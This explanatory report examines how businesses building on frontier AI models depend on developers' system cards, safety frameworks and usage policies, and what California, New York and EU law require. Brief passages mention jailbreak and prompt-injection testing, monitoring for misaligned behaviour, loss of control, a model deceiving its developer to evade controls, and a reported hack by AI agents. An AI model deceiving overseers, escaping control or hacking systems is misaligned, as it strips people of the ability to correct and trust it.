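# How businesses that build on frontier AI models rely on developers' safety disclosures, and the risks this creates

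## What do frontier AI developers publish about safety, and what does it cover?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models and sell access to them. Downstream businesses, which are far more numerous, don't train models themselves. They use a developer's model to build or run products such as a bank's help desk or a tool that drafts contracts.

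A safety disclosure is any document in which a developer tells outsiders about a model's risks, tests or safeguards (the measures that prevent harmful use or output). Developers publish a good deal of this material, and some documents run to hundreds of pages. They are a downstream business's main source of information about how the model behaved before it went on sale, and the business has to decide how much to rely on them.

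### From the developer to the customer

A hypothetical but ordinary example is a chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website. Customers ask it about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and whether they can take two medicines together.

Suppose a business builds on Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic holds the weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model. It knows what went into the training data and has every test result, published or not. It can retrain the model, change the filters around it or withdraw it from sale.

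Developers sell access to their models directly and through cloud companies. The newsletter Natural 20 listed cloud marketplaces among the outlets for Claude Fable 5. The cloud host decides which versions to offer and in which regions, and it can add filters, but it cannot retrain the model. The contract determines whether the host stores traffic or passes any of it to the developer, which matters because some safeguards work only if the developer can monitor how the model is used. For example, OpenAI monitors all tool-using activity in the external deployment of its GPT-6 Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the model's operators intend. A business that buys a model through a host should ask whether the developer's monitoring still covers its use.

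The software firm that builds the assistant comes next. It uses the model through an application programming interface (API), sending text over the network and getting text back, while the weights stay on the host's machines. The firm writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's first message. It can connect the model to other software, such as the stock database or the booking calendar (called tool use). Where the developer allows it, the firm can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. The firm can read its own prompts and logs but not the developer's training data, and it learns about the developer's tests only what the developer chooses to disclose.

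The pharmacy buys the finished assistant. It typically gets a settings page and perhaps the chat logs, but it may never see the system prompt. It can decide which leaflets the assistant may quote and when a human pharmacist takes over. The EU's AI Act calls the software firm the "provider" of the AI system and the pharmacy its "deployer". The customer sees a chat window and controls only what they type, though a determined customer can influence the assistant a lot that way.

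The chain is shorter with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. If the software firm ran such a model on its own computers, it would lose the developer's filters and monitoring unless it rebuilt them. The safety behaviour the developer trained into the weights would remain, but fine-tuning can erode it, sometimes by accident.

So the companies that know the most about the model know the least about the pharmacy's customers, and vice versa. The deployment context consists of the users, sector, language, tools, instructions and settings, and the developer knows little about it when writing its disclosures.

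Developers also apply safeguards at several stages. In an October 2024 plan that it keeps on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described four layers around its models: control over who gets access, real-time filters on prompts and answers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a quick response to newly found jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). These add to the refusals a model learns in training. The same weights can therefore be released as two products, and a claim about "the model" may be true of only one of them. For example, Anthropic sells Claude Fable to everyone, with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, and offers the same model to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos, with looser filters.

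### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks across all its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have since drawn on the idea. By December 2025 twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a group that evaluates frontier models.

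Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. The chief executive and a designated "responsible scaling officer" propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them. Its core is a table of four capability thresholds: help with making known chemical or biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and AI that automates research in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ because Anthropic wants the industry-wide measures but will not commit to them unilaterally. It argues that if a cautious developer stopped while others carried on, the world might be less safe.

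Some of the policy's commitments are fairly concrete. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic commits to keeping its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. It is vaguer about how it will judge that a model has crossed a threshold, and admits that it cannot yet give much advance detail about which tests will decide. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risk, with examples in a footnote such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It does not cover everyday risks to a business, such as a pharmacy's concern about wrong advice on medicines. For other concerns, it refers readers to the company's usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

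A system card, also called a model card, is a report on one model, published at or near release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 appeared with the models on 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests, and outside groups ran some. This document has the most information for a downstream business, but its figures need careful reading. In one test, Anthropic sent the model plainly harmful requests in sixteen policy areas and seven languages. It ran the test through the API with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer app, with a near-final version of the system prompt it uses there. Anthropic ran two other tests in the same two settings.

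| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests: response did not help with the harm | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Single harmless requests on sensitive subjects: model wrongly declined | 0% | 0.34% |
| Longer child-safety conversations: model behaved appropriately throughout | 84% | 100% |

In the first row, the bare model on the API failed 5.33% of the time, about eleven times the 0.47% rate on claude.ai, although the weights are identical. Every request in that row was harmful by design, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. Anthropic also graded strictly and left out the extra filters it runs in production. In many of the failures, the model refused a request about illegal drugs but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm. Neither rate applies to the pharmacy's assistant, which runs on a system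 prompt that the software firm wrote. Anthropic encourages API customers to put safeguards in their system prompts, but this advice is on page 66, at the end of the discussion of child safety.

Readers who compare two developers' cards by label alone could also get the ranking backwards, because "refusal rate" can mean different things. It is usually the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, so higher is better. In this card, Anthropic uses it for the share of harmless requests that the model declined, shown in the second row of the table, so lower is better. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports a "harmless response rate", which also counts answers that steer the user somewhere safer without declining.

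A card does not report tests of the products that businesses build on the model, and it soon becomes outdated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to 5.1 on 9 November, just under ten weeks after the 5.1 card. The new model has its own card, with a similar sequence of chapters, judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

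Risk reports, a newer type of document, give a developer's overall argument about how dangerous its models are and why it considers the danger acceptable, whereas a card covers a single release. Anthropic's framework requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering every model publicly available on a stated date. In-house experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve it. Anthropic publishes a version with passages removed for legal, commercial, security or privacy reasons, and commits to disclosing that each cut exists.

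The latest example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report predates Claude Fable 5.1, and the September card describes how that model changes the August assessment. Readers therefore need both documents for the full argument, which is about catastrophic risk.

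A usage policy sets out what a developer's customers may and may not do. It applies from the day a customer starts using the model and covers the developer's whole product range. Anthropic describes its own as a list of prohibited uses and requirements for high-risk and other specific uses. For instance, business customers who serve minors must add further safeguards. A company that supplies a pharmacy with a tool built on the model should probably read this document first, because it is the one the company can breach. But the policy contains no evidence about the model's performance, so the company can comply fully and still not know how often the model gets a dose wrong.

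### Why frameworks stop at catastrophe

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says frameworks are most useful for risks with four features. The model must add danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines already offer. The harm must be severe and large, on the order of many people seriously hurt or tens of billions of dollars lost. There must be a credible way for the harm to happen, even if it is unlikely. And the harm must come too fast, or be too hard to undo, for people to wait for the first case before reacting.

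Biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure fit this description well. Loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims that conflict with their operators' and escape correction, also fits, except that there is less evidence for how it would happen. By the Forum's test, a framework would not cover the pharmacy's assistant wrongly telling a customer that two medicines are safe together. The error could kill someone, but it would not cost tens of billions of dollars, a bad website could have caused the same harm, and the pharmacy could switch the assistant off after the first case.

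This is a sound reason to give catastrophic risks special treatment. Only the developer can protect its weights from theft or decide not to release a model, and no pharmacy can test for bioweapon skills. The Forum adds that many developers also have broader policies for other risks. The argument is a weaker reason to leave everyday harms out of the framework altogether, because small harms add up when thousands of products share one model, and two developers' frameworks already include some of these harms. In METR's comparison, eleven of the twelve frameworks address biological or chemical weapons in some form. Cohere's is the exception and instead lists illegal discrimination, insecure code and child sexual exploitation. NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination at scale alongside the usual catastrophic risks.

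The pharmacy would worry about wrong answers, unequal treatment of customers, leaks of their data, and harm to people who are ill, old or in distress. System cards touch on most of these. The Fable 5.1 card reports tests on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, social bias and factual errors. On questions it had to answer from memory, the model declined to answer less often than Claude Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. That is a poor trade for a pharmacy, where "ask the pharmacist" is nearly always an acceptable reply. For data leaks, the closest tests in the card are on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. The chapter with tests on harmful requests, child safety, mental health and bias takes up about 18 pages, compared with about 27 for the chapter on the model's own welfare.

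A downstream business can use these documents in its due diligence, the checks a company makes on a supplier before relying on it. The software firm, for example, would find the two columns in the card, notice that neither describes its own product, and run tests with its own system prompt. A business can instead keep the documents on file as protection against blame, to show an insurer, a regulator or a court that it chose a model with a long safety report. Or it can choose a model on price and a good demonstration without reading the documents.

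## What must developers tell the businesses that build on their models?

Before August 2025, neither the EU nor any US state required developers to publish safety information about frontier models. Developers usually issued a system card with a major release, but a business customer had no right to one.

OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 is the clearest example. The model launched on 14 April 2025 through the API only, not in ChatGPT, so its first customers were software developers and businesses (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI published no system card for it, but did publish one for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models released the same month. Asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to passages in OpenAI's safety framework and in a 2023 blog post, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. Under those policies, OpenAI gives priority to severe harms and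 to models more powerful than any already on the market.

That is a reasonable way to ration tests for bioweapons risk, but it doesn't help a business about to swap one model for another. SplxAI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tried such a swap. It had already tested GPT-4o, which many businesses were using, as a financial-adviser chatbot with 11 security rules in its system prompt. It then gave GPT-4.1 the same prompt and simulated more than 1,000 cases. GPT-4.1 was three times more likely to go off-topic and allow intentional misuse. Adding OpenAI's prompting advice to the old prompt didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse. A prompt written from scratch did better but took the team four to five hours.

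SplxAI tested only one kind of chatbot and has a commercial interest in finding problems, so the factor of three may not hold elsewhere. But a business that upgraded and kept its old prompt could have lost protection, and no OpenAI document would have warned it. Safety scores became available when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT the following month. VentureBeat reported that the model scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where it did worse than o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini.

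### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

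Each time a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an old one, it must publish a transparency report. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, lists seven things that every report must contain:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
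- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

All of this would fit on a product page. A developer can also put it in a system card, which then counts as the report.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A risk is "catastrophic" if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to cause the harm in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a chemical weapon or escaping its developer's control. The requirement doesn't cover everyday errors such as a wrong medicine dose, and neither do the developers' own frameworks.

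SB 53 probably would not have helped GPT-4.1's customers much. If the model was large enough for the law to apply, OpenAI would have had to publish the seven items. But the law requires summaries of the assessments a developer makes under its own framework, and OpenAI cited its framework to explain why there was no report. The law would not have required OpenAI to publish the jailbreak scores.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives business customers some reason to trust a card's claims about bioweapons. The ban doesn't cover claims about accuracy or everyday misuse, so a business misled about those would have to rely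 on other laws or its contract. Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if they describe what kind of material they cut and why.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but not to their customers, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about an incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, combined summary each year. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The pharmacy from the earlier example could therefore file a report, but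 it couldn't read other companies' reports.

SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, deaths or injuries from loss of control and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the narrower scope a mistake.

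New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers rewrote it in March 2026 to match California's SB 53, removing an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It requires the same transparency report as SB 53. Cooley notes that the New York law still differs in giving developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, allowing fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requiring large developers to file a statement about their ownership and contacts. The state's Department of Financial Services has already opened registration, and the attorney general has set up an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

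None of this gives business customers more information about a model. But unlike California's agency, the Department can write rules, including "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could later require developers to disclose, say, the error rates that businesses need, though it has no obligation to.

According to Governor Kathy Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a developer reporting an incident with a model that an unaffiliated company has modified may describe the limits of what it knows. This is fair to the developer, but it means the business that changed the model may be the only one able to explain what happened.

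Illinois has passed a third law, SB 315, which adds annual independent audits from 2028. Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. METR (2026) points out that these audits check whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe.

### What the EU requires

Unlike the three state laws, the EU's AI Act requires developers to give documentation to the businesses that build on their models. Under Article 53(1)(b), a developer of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation, keep it up to date and make it available to any "provider of AI systems" that intends to build the model into its product. In the pharmacy example, that provider is the software firm. The pharmacy, as deployer, has no right to the documentation under this article. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text, as amended by the Digital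 Omnibus.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The documentation must give the software firm "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable the firm to meet its own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. The left column below lists these items, with two overlapping ones on inputs and outputs merged. The right column applies each item to the pharmacy's assistant.

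| Annex XII item | Use to the firm building the assistant |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the types of system the model can go into | Whether the developer had health questions from the public in mind |
| Acceptable use policies | Which uses would break the rules |
| Release date and methods of distribution | How old the model is and where to buy it |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | How to connect the stock database |
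| Versions of relevant software | Which versions to install |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Very little |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Whether the model can read a photo of a prescription or a long leaflet |
| Licence | What the firm may legally do with the model |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions and tools | How to build the product |
| Data used for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and curation | In broad terms, whether medical material went in |

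Most of the list is what an engineer needs to get the product running. It doesn't include test results, error rates or known failures. Article 53(1)(a) requires developers to record their evaluation results in a separate file and show it to the AI Office and national authorities on request.

A software firm could argue that it is entitled to more, because Annex XII is only a minimum and nobody can have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how often it fails. The developer could reply that the duty is subject to protection for trade secrets and confidential business information. Article 53 doesn't specify how much a developer can withhold on those grounds.

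Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, on which a developer records details such as the model's intended purpose, known limitations and integration requirements. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) says that the form largely keeps the Act's division between what authorities see and what businesses see, and concludes that the form leaves the main gaps open. I would give the Code slightly more credit, because signatories to the transparency chapter also commit to answering justified requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

 

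OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code. Meta declined and has to show the Commission that it complies another way. The Code's safety chapter also requires developers to send the AI Office a detailed report on each of the most capable models, but they must publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. METR notes that signatories must also tell the businesses that use their models how to report a serious incident.

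Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. To qualify, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, and license the model so that people can use, modify and redistribute it. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A business that builds on a small open-source model can therefore inspect the weights but has no right to the Annex XII documents, which the developer of a frontier open-weight model must still provide.

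### When a business becomes a model provider

A business that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The European Commission set out this threshold in guidelines of July 2025, which treat such a business as the provider of a new model.

Developers rarely publish that figure. If the business can't find or estimate it, the guidelines set the limit at a third of a fixed threshold instead. The limit is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk, where the threshold is 10²⁵, and about 3.3 × 10²² for other models, where the threshold is 10²³.

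Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose the software firm fine-tunes a model with a trillion parameters on ten million tokens, or roughly 15,000 pages of pharmacy conversations. That takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/55,000 of the lower estimate for a systemic-risk model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that the AI Office had indicated that it expected very few such businesses to be in scope. A business that does exceed the threshold has to document only its own modification.

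The threshold spares thousands of small firms from obligations they couldn't meet. But computing power is a crude measure of risk, because even a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Williams and colleagues describe how a business that modifies a model may know too little about it to spot the risks it has added, while the developer can't predict every modification that customers will make.

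A business can also take on more duties without training the model. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, can become the legal provider of a high-risk system. An employer that thought it was only a customer would then have to meet the same requirements as a company that sells hiring software.

### What the maker of a hiring tool has to prove

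Punzi and colleagues, who worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank, examine those requirements. Their example is a tool that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants against a job description and produce a shortlist for a recruiter, who makes the final decision. The AI Act classes such tools as high-risk. The duties on their makers were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027.

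The maker of the tool is legally responsible for showing that the whole system complies, including the part it bought. It must manage risks, check its data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give instructions to the employer, make human oversight possible, and show that the tool is accurate and secure. Punzi and colleagues broke these duties down into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, with as many as 22 questions for a single item. The questions are based on the researchers' own reading of the law, and the toolkit has not yet been tested with users in real projects.

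The table below is about the score that the tool gives each applicant. Its first two columns adapt examples from the paper, and the third compares them with Annex XII.

| What the firm must show | Evidence it can produce itself | What Annex XII adds |
|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't unfairly disadvantage a group | Scores for test CVs with varied applicant profiles | No bias test results |
| The features behind the score are relevant to the job | Tests that remove one feature of a CV and record how the score changes | Nothing on how the model weighs features |
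| The tool suits the CVs it will receive | A description of the expected formats and languages, with known limits | The type and origin of the model's data |
| The firm understands how the tool arrives at a score | Its prompts and the measures it used to check the scores | The architecture, but not the reasons for design choices |
| The tool copes when the model changes or fails | Version control, monitoring and a fallback | Up-to-date documentation, but no advance notice of changes |

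The firm can produce a lot of the evidence itself. Without the developer's help, it could discover that removing a university's name from a CV moves an applicant from tenth place to fortieth. If the model is closed, the firm can't look inside it to find out why. With an open model it can run further analyses on the model itself, though Punzi and colleagues caution that open models are also hard to interpret.

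They argue that the fuller file reserved for authorities, which includes training methods and the reasons for major design choices, would help firms comply. It probably would, but I suspect evaluation results would help more.

 

A firm that knows why a developer chose a training method still knows little about how the model scores an Italian CV for a job as a bank teller. A bias test might help more, provided the developer also disclosed the languages and prompts it used. System cards sometimes include such tests, as the Fable 5.1 card does, but Annex XII doesn't require them, so a firm can't count on the next card to include them.

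The shortage of information also affects the employer and the applicant. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the main elements of the decision and the tool's role in it. The employer relies on the toolmaker for the answer, and the toolmaker relies in part on the developer.

The Act's remedy is a written contract between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers. Article 25(4) requires the contract to specify the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. A toolmaker could use this to ask for bias results by language, the conditions of each test, and notice before the model changes. But the article leaves the details to negotiation, and a small software firm has little leverage over a frontier developer. The AI Office can recommend voluntary standard terms, which would help, but had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. In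 the meantime, they point to sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law and model clauses drafted for public buyers with the Commission's support.

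## Do businesses read these documents before they choose a model?

Most businesses probably don't read these documents before choosing a model, though no one seems to have measured this directly. The surveys of business buyers described below cover data security, staffing and suppliers' use of AI, but none reports how many buyers read a system card before choosing a model. The other evidence comes from interviews with people who build AI products, government purchasing rules and counts of the documents. Product teams usually test a model before releasing a product, but few start from the developer's account of its risks. US federal agencies now have to request a card when they buy a language model, but they may not read it.

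### How product teams pick a model

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) carried out the most detailed study of these habits, *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. They interviewed 16 people who build software on models that someone else trained, surveyed another 86, and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI systems. Each interview lasted about an hour and covered the stages of a product's life in order, from choosing the model to running the finished software.

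| What interviewees did about possible failures | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Tested for failures | 14 |
| Relied on the supplying company to prevent them | 8 |
| Looked up information about the model's risks | 5 |
| Examined the contents of datasets | 3 |
| Worked out who the users were and what was sensitive for them | 3 |

Half of them trusted the reputation of the company that supplied the model, data or service. One, an open-source developer with 15 years in software, said that many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side." Only five looked up information about a model's robustness or ethical risks, for example in research papers or benchmark results. Most of the effort went into later testing, which varied a lot in quality. Some teams asked the model a few random questions, while others combined automated scoring with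 human review.

The survey doesn't measure how common these habits are among a larger group. To keep it short, Gao and colleagues asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded looking up a model's risks. They also published no survey score for relying on suppliers. Among survey respondents, 96% rated checking a model's training data as "very" or "extremely" important, but only three of the 16 interviewees had examined any datasets. Although the two groups are different people, the gap is a reason to distrust surveys that ask businesses how much they care about safety.

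Some businesses may have tried to read the documents and found little of use. Survey respondents rated poor documentation and a shortage of staff as their biggest obstacles, both at 4.26 on a five-point scale. One interviewee complained that the published benchmarks often didn't match the subject of the project.

Reading usage policies and statements of intended use might help businesses avoid irresponsible or unintended use, which these documents address directly. Such use, which includes relying too heavily on a system's answers, played a part in 30.9% of the 874 incidents. Survey respondents rated it the least important of eight concerns, though still at 4.21 out of 5. The database doesn't record what the companies involved had read, so it can't show that reading would have prevented any incidents.

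The study also has limits as evidence about frontier models. Eleven of the 16 interviewees came from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing downloadable models, and six worked on computer vision. Their projects included speech recognition and image search, and many would have used older or smaller models than those a frontier developer sells. Only two built systems whose failure could kill someone or do serious damage. The findings also rely on the interviewees' own accounts of their behaviour. The interviewees may be more careful than average, because people who volunteer an hour to discuss AI safety probably think about it more than most. Gao and colleagues contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them.

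A second set of interviews involved people who more closely resemble a frontier developer's ordinary customers. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025. The interviewees worked on products such as a legal research tool, a car's voice interface and a system that summarises clinical conversations, and most used a developer's model through an API. Twelve began with what they called "vibe checks", trying some prompts and judging the answers by feel. Seven consulted public benchmarks or leaderboards, which rank models by test score, to help choose a model. None ran a full suite of public benchmarks on their product, and one described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

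A vibe check can be careful. One data scientist, who worked on tools for law enforcement, first typed in prompts by hand to learn what to look for. The data scientist then generated many answers with different models, system prompts and settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate. This gives the team results from its own prompts and users, which no system card contains.

Small trials miss rare failures, though. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 200, a team that tries 20 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. A developer can run far more tests, so its card might include a failure that the team's own trial would miss. Published results could also help teams diagnose failures. Van der Maden and colleagues describe teams that often found that a product had failed but couldn't work out whether the fault lay in the prompt, the model, or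 the step that looks up documents for the model to use. The model's published error rate on a similar task would at least suggest where to look first.

Van der Maden and colleagues list ten evaluation practices, and reading a developer's safety documents is not among them. However, they asked people how they test products, so some participants may have read these documents without thinking to mention it.

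Buyers may also find the numbers in these documents meaningless. For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), Samson, Gornishka and colleagues interviewed 18 people at the City of Amsterdam, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers, about how they choose language models. The two lead researchers also work for the city. Interviewees found leaderboards confusing and couldn't connect a score to their own task. Even technical staff didn't know widely used tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Interviewees also said that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even where another would do the job equally well and suit the city's values better. These findings are about leaderboards, but system cards contain many similar scores.

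The city tested more than 30 models itself, in Dutch, and published simple ratings, such as one to five for factual accuracy and for honesty about gaps in a model's knowledge. A board of nine staff members helped decide what to measure. They wanted models to treat people equally and accepted that a model might fail to answer, as long as it was honest about its limits. They gave lower priority to violent or harmful language, which accounts for a large part of the testing developers report in their system cards. The 429 users of the city's internal chatbot who answered similar questions cared most about quality and factual accuracy. Buyers with these priorities could reasonably skip much of a system card, but few businesses have the staff to run their own tests instead.

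These 53 interviews suggest that businesses usually choose a model by reputation, ranking or a quick trial, and that most teams do some testing of their own. Far fewer seem to take the more careful approach of reading the developer's results first and designing tests to fill the gaps. The interviews don't give a percentage for businesses in general, and no one has counted how many take that approach.

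### What purchasing departments ask suppliers

Many businesses never choose a model. The pharmacy chain, for example, buys a finished assistant, and its purchasing staff would normally send the software firm a questionnaire. Security and privacy specialists then review the answers, and lawyers write the important ones into the contract. Universities have a shared questionnaire, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), whose latest version has a section on AI. A buyer could use a questionnaire to ask which model a product runs on and to request the model's card and evidence that the card's results hold for the product.

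Buyers seldom read these documents before choosing a model, according to techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), mainly because most purchasing staff don't know how to interpret a model card. techUK based this conclusion on a half-day workshop with AI sellers, buyers, lawyers and consultants, so it is informed opinion and not a count of how many buyers read the documents. As a trade association for the British technology industry, techUK also has some interest in blaming buyers' lack of knowledge, though it is just as blunt about sellers, whose disclosures it calls "largely inadequate".

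University buyers ask mostly about their data when they review AI products. EDUCAUSE, the association for technology in higher education, polled its members in May 2025 for *AI-Related Procurement*. Of the 270 responses, 49% came from people whose purchasing process took AI into account. The most common subjects of review were the security of the institution's data and compliance with data laws (86% each), followed by whether the seller would train models on that data (77%). Algorithmic bias came last, at 30%. Only 36% of those with an AI purchasing process reviewed a product again after buying it, so most would miss a change of model. EDUCAUSE couldn't match responses to institutions, so several may have come from the same university.

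These priorities make sense for a university, which has legal duties to protect its students' records. But the relevant information is in contracts and security certificates, and system cards contain little of it. A purchasing department can therefore do thorough due diligence on an AI product without needing the developer's safety disclosures.

Banks have trouble with an earlier step, finding out which of their suppliers use AI. MBA NewsLink's *AI Vendor Risk Ties Cybersecurity as Top Concern for Financial Institutions* covers a survey of 173 financial services professionals, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 72% were only partially aware of which suppliers used AI, and no organisation felt extremely confident about managing the risk. Ncontracts, the company behind the survey, sells software for managing supplier risk, so it benefits from worrying results.

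The staffing figures make the results easier to believe. Most programmes that check suppliers (63%) have only one or two full-time employees, and more than half handle at least 300 suppliers. Two people sharing 300 suppliers have about 12 hours a year for each, including every renewal and security check, which leaves little time to read a long system card.

Even a buyer with plenty of time may not be able to find out whose model is in a product. LaCasse's *How shadow AI and hidden subprocessors are challenging governance and compliance efforts* reports on a review of 2,400 software providers that advertise AI features. In 63.6% of cases, the provider's data protection documents failed to disclose processing by another AI company. DataGrail, which carried out the review, sells privacy software, and its chief executive used the findings to argue that buyers need better ways of tracking their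 suppliers. The review covered standard documents, and some providers might well name the developer if a customer asked, but a customer who doesn't ask can't tell which system card to read. According to techUK, sellers also add AI to products that customers have already bought, sometimes without telling them, so the checks those customers made before buying could not have covered the model.

### Government buyers

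US federal agencies have to ask for the documents. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out the rule as director of the Office of Management and Budget, the White House agency that oversees federal spending and management. An agency that invites bids for a large language model must request four things from the vendor:

- the usage policy
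- model, system or data cards
- guides for users
- a way for users to report bad outputs

Agencies must also ask about models that come inside other software, which many private buyers don't do.

The rule, however, implements President Trump's 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" and has little to do with safety. Agencies must use the documents to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral. They may also use them to compare bids on other grounds if they announced this in advance. An official who did only what the rule requires would look for results on accuracy and political bias, and could ignore the chapters on self-harm or cyberattacks.

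For riskier uses, an agency can request more, including the methods and results of bias tests. It can also ask a reseller what filters, instructions or training it has added to the developer's model. This information would be useful to any buyer, because it describes the product on sale. But Vought concedes in his memorandum that what a reseller can provide depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. The requirements don't cover national security systems or models under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still do their own checks on the open-source models. The requirements expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

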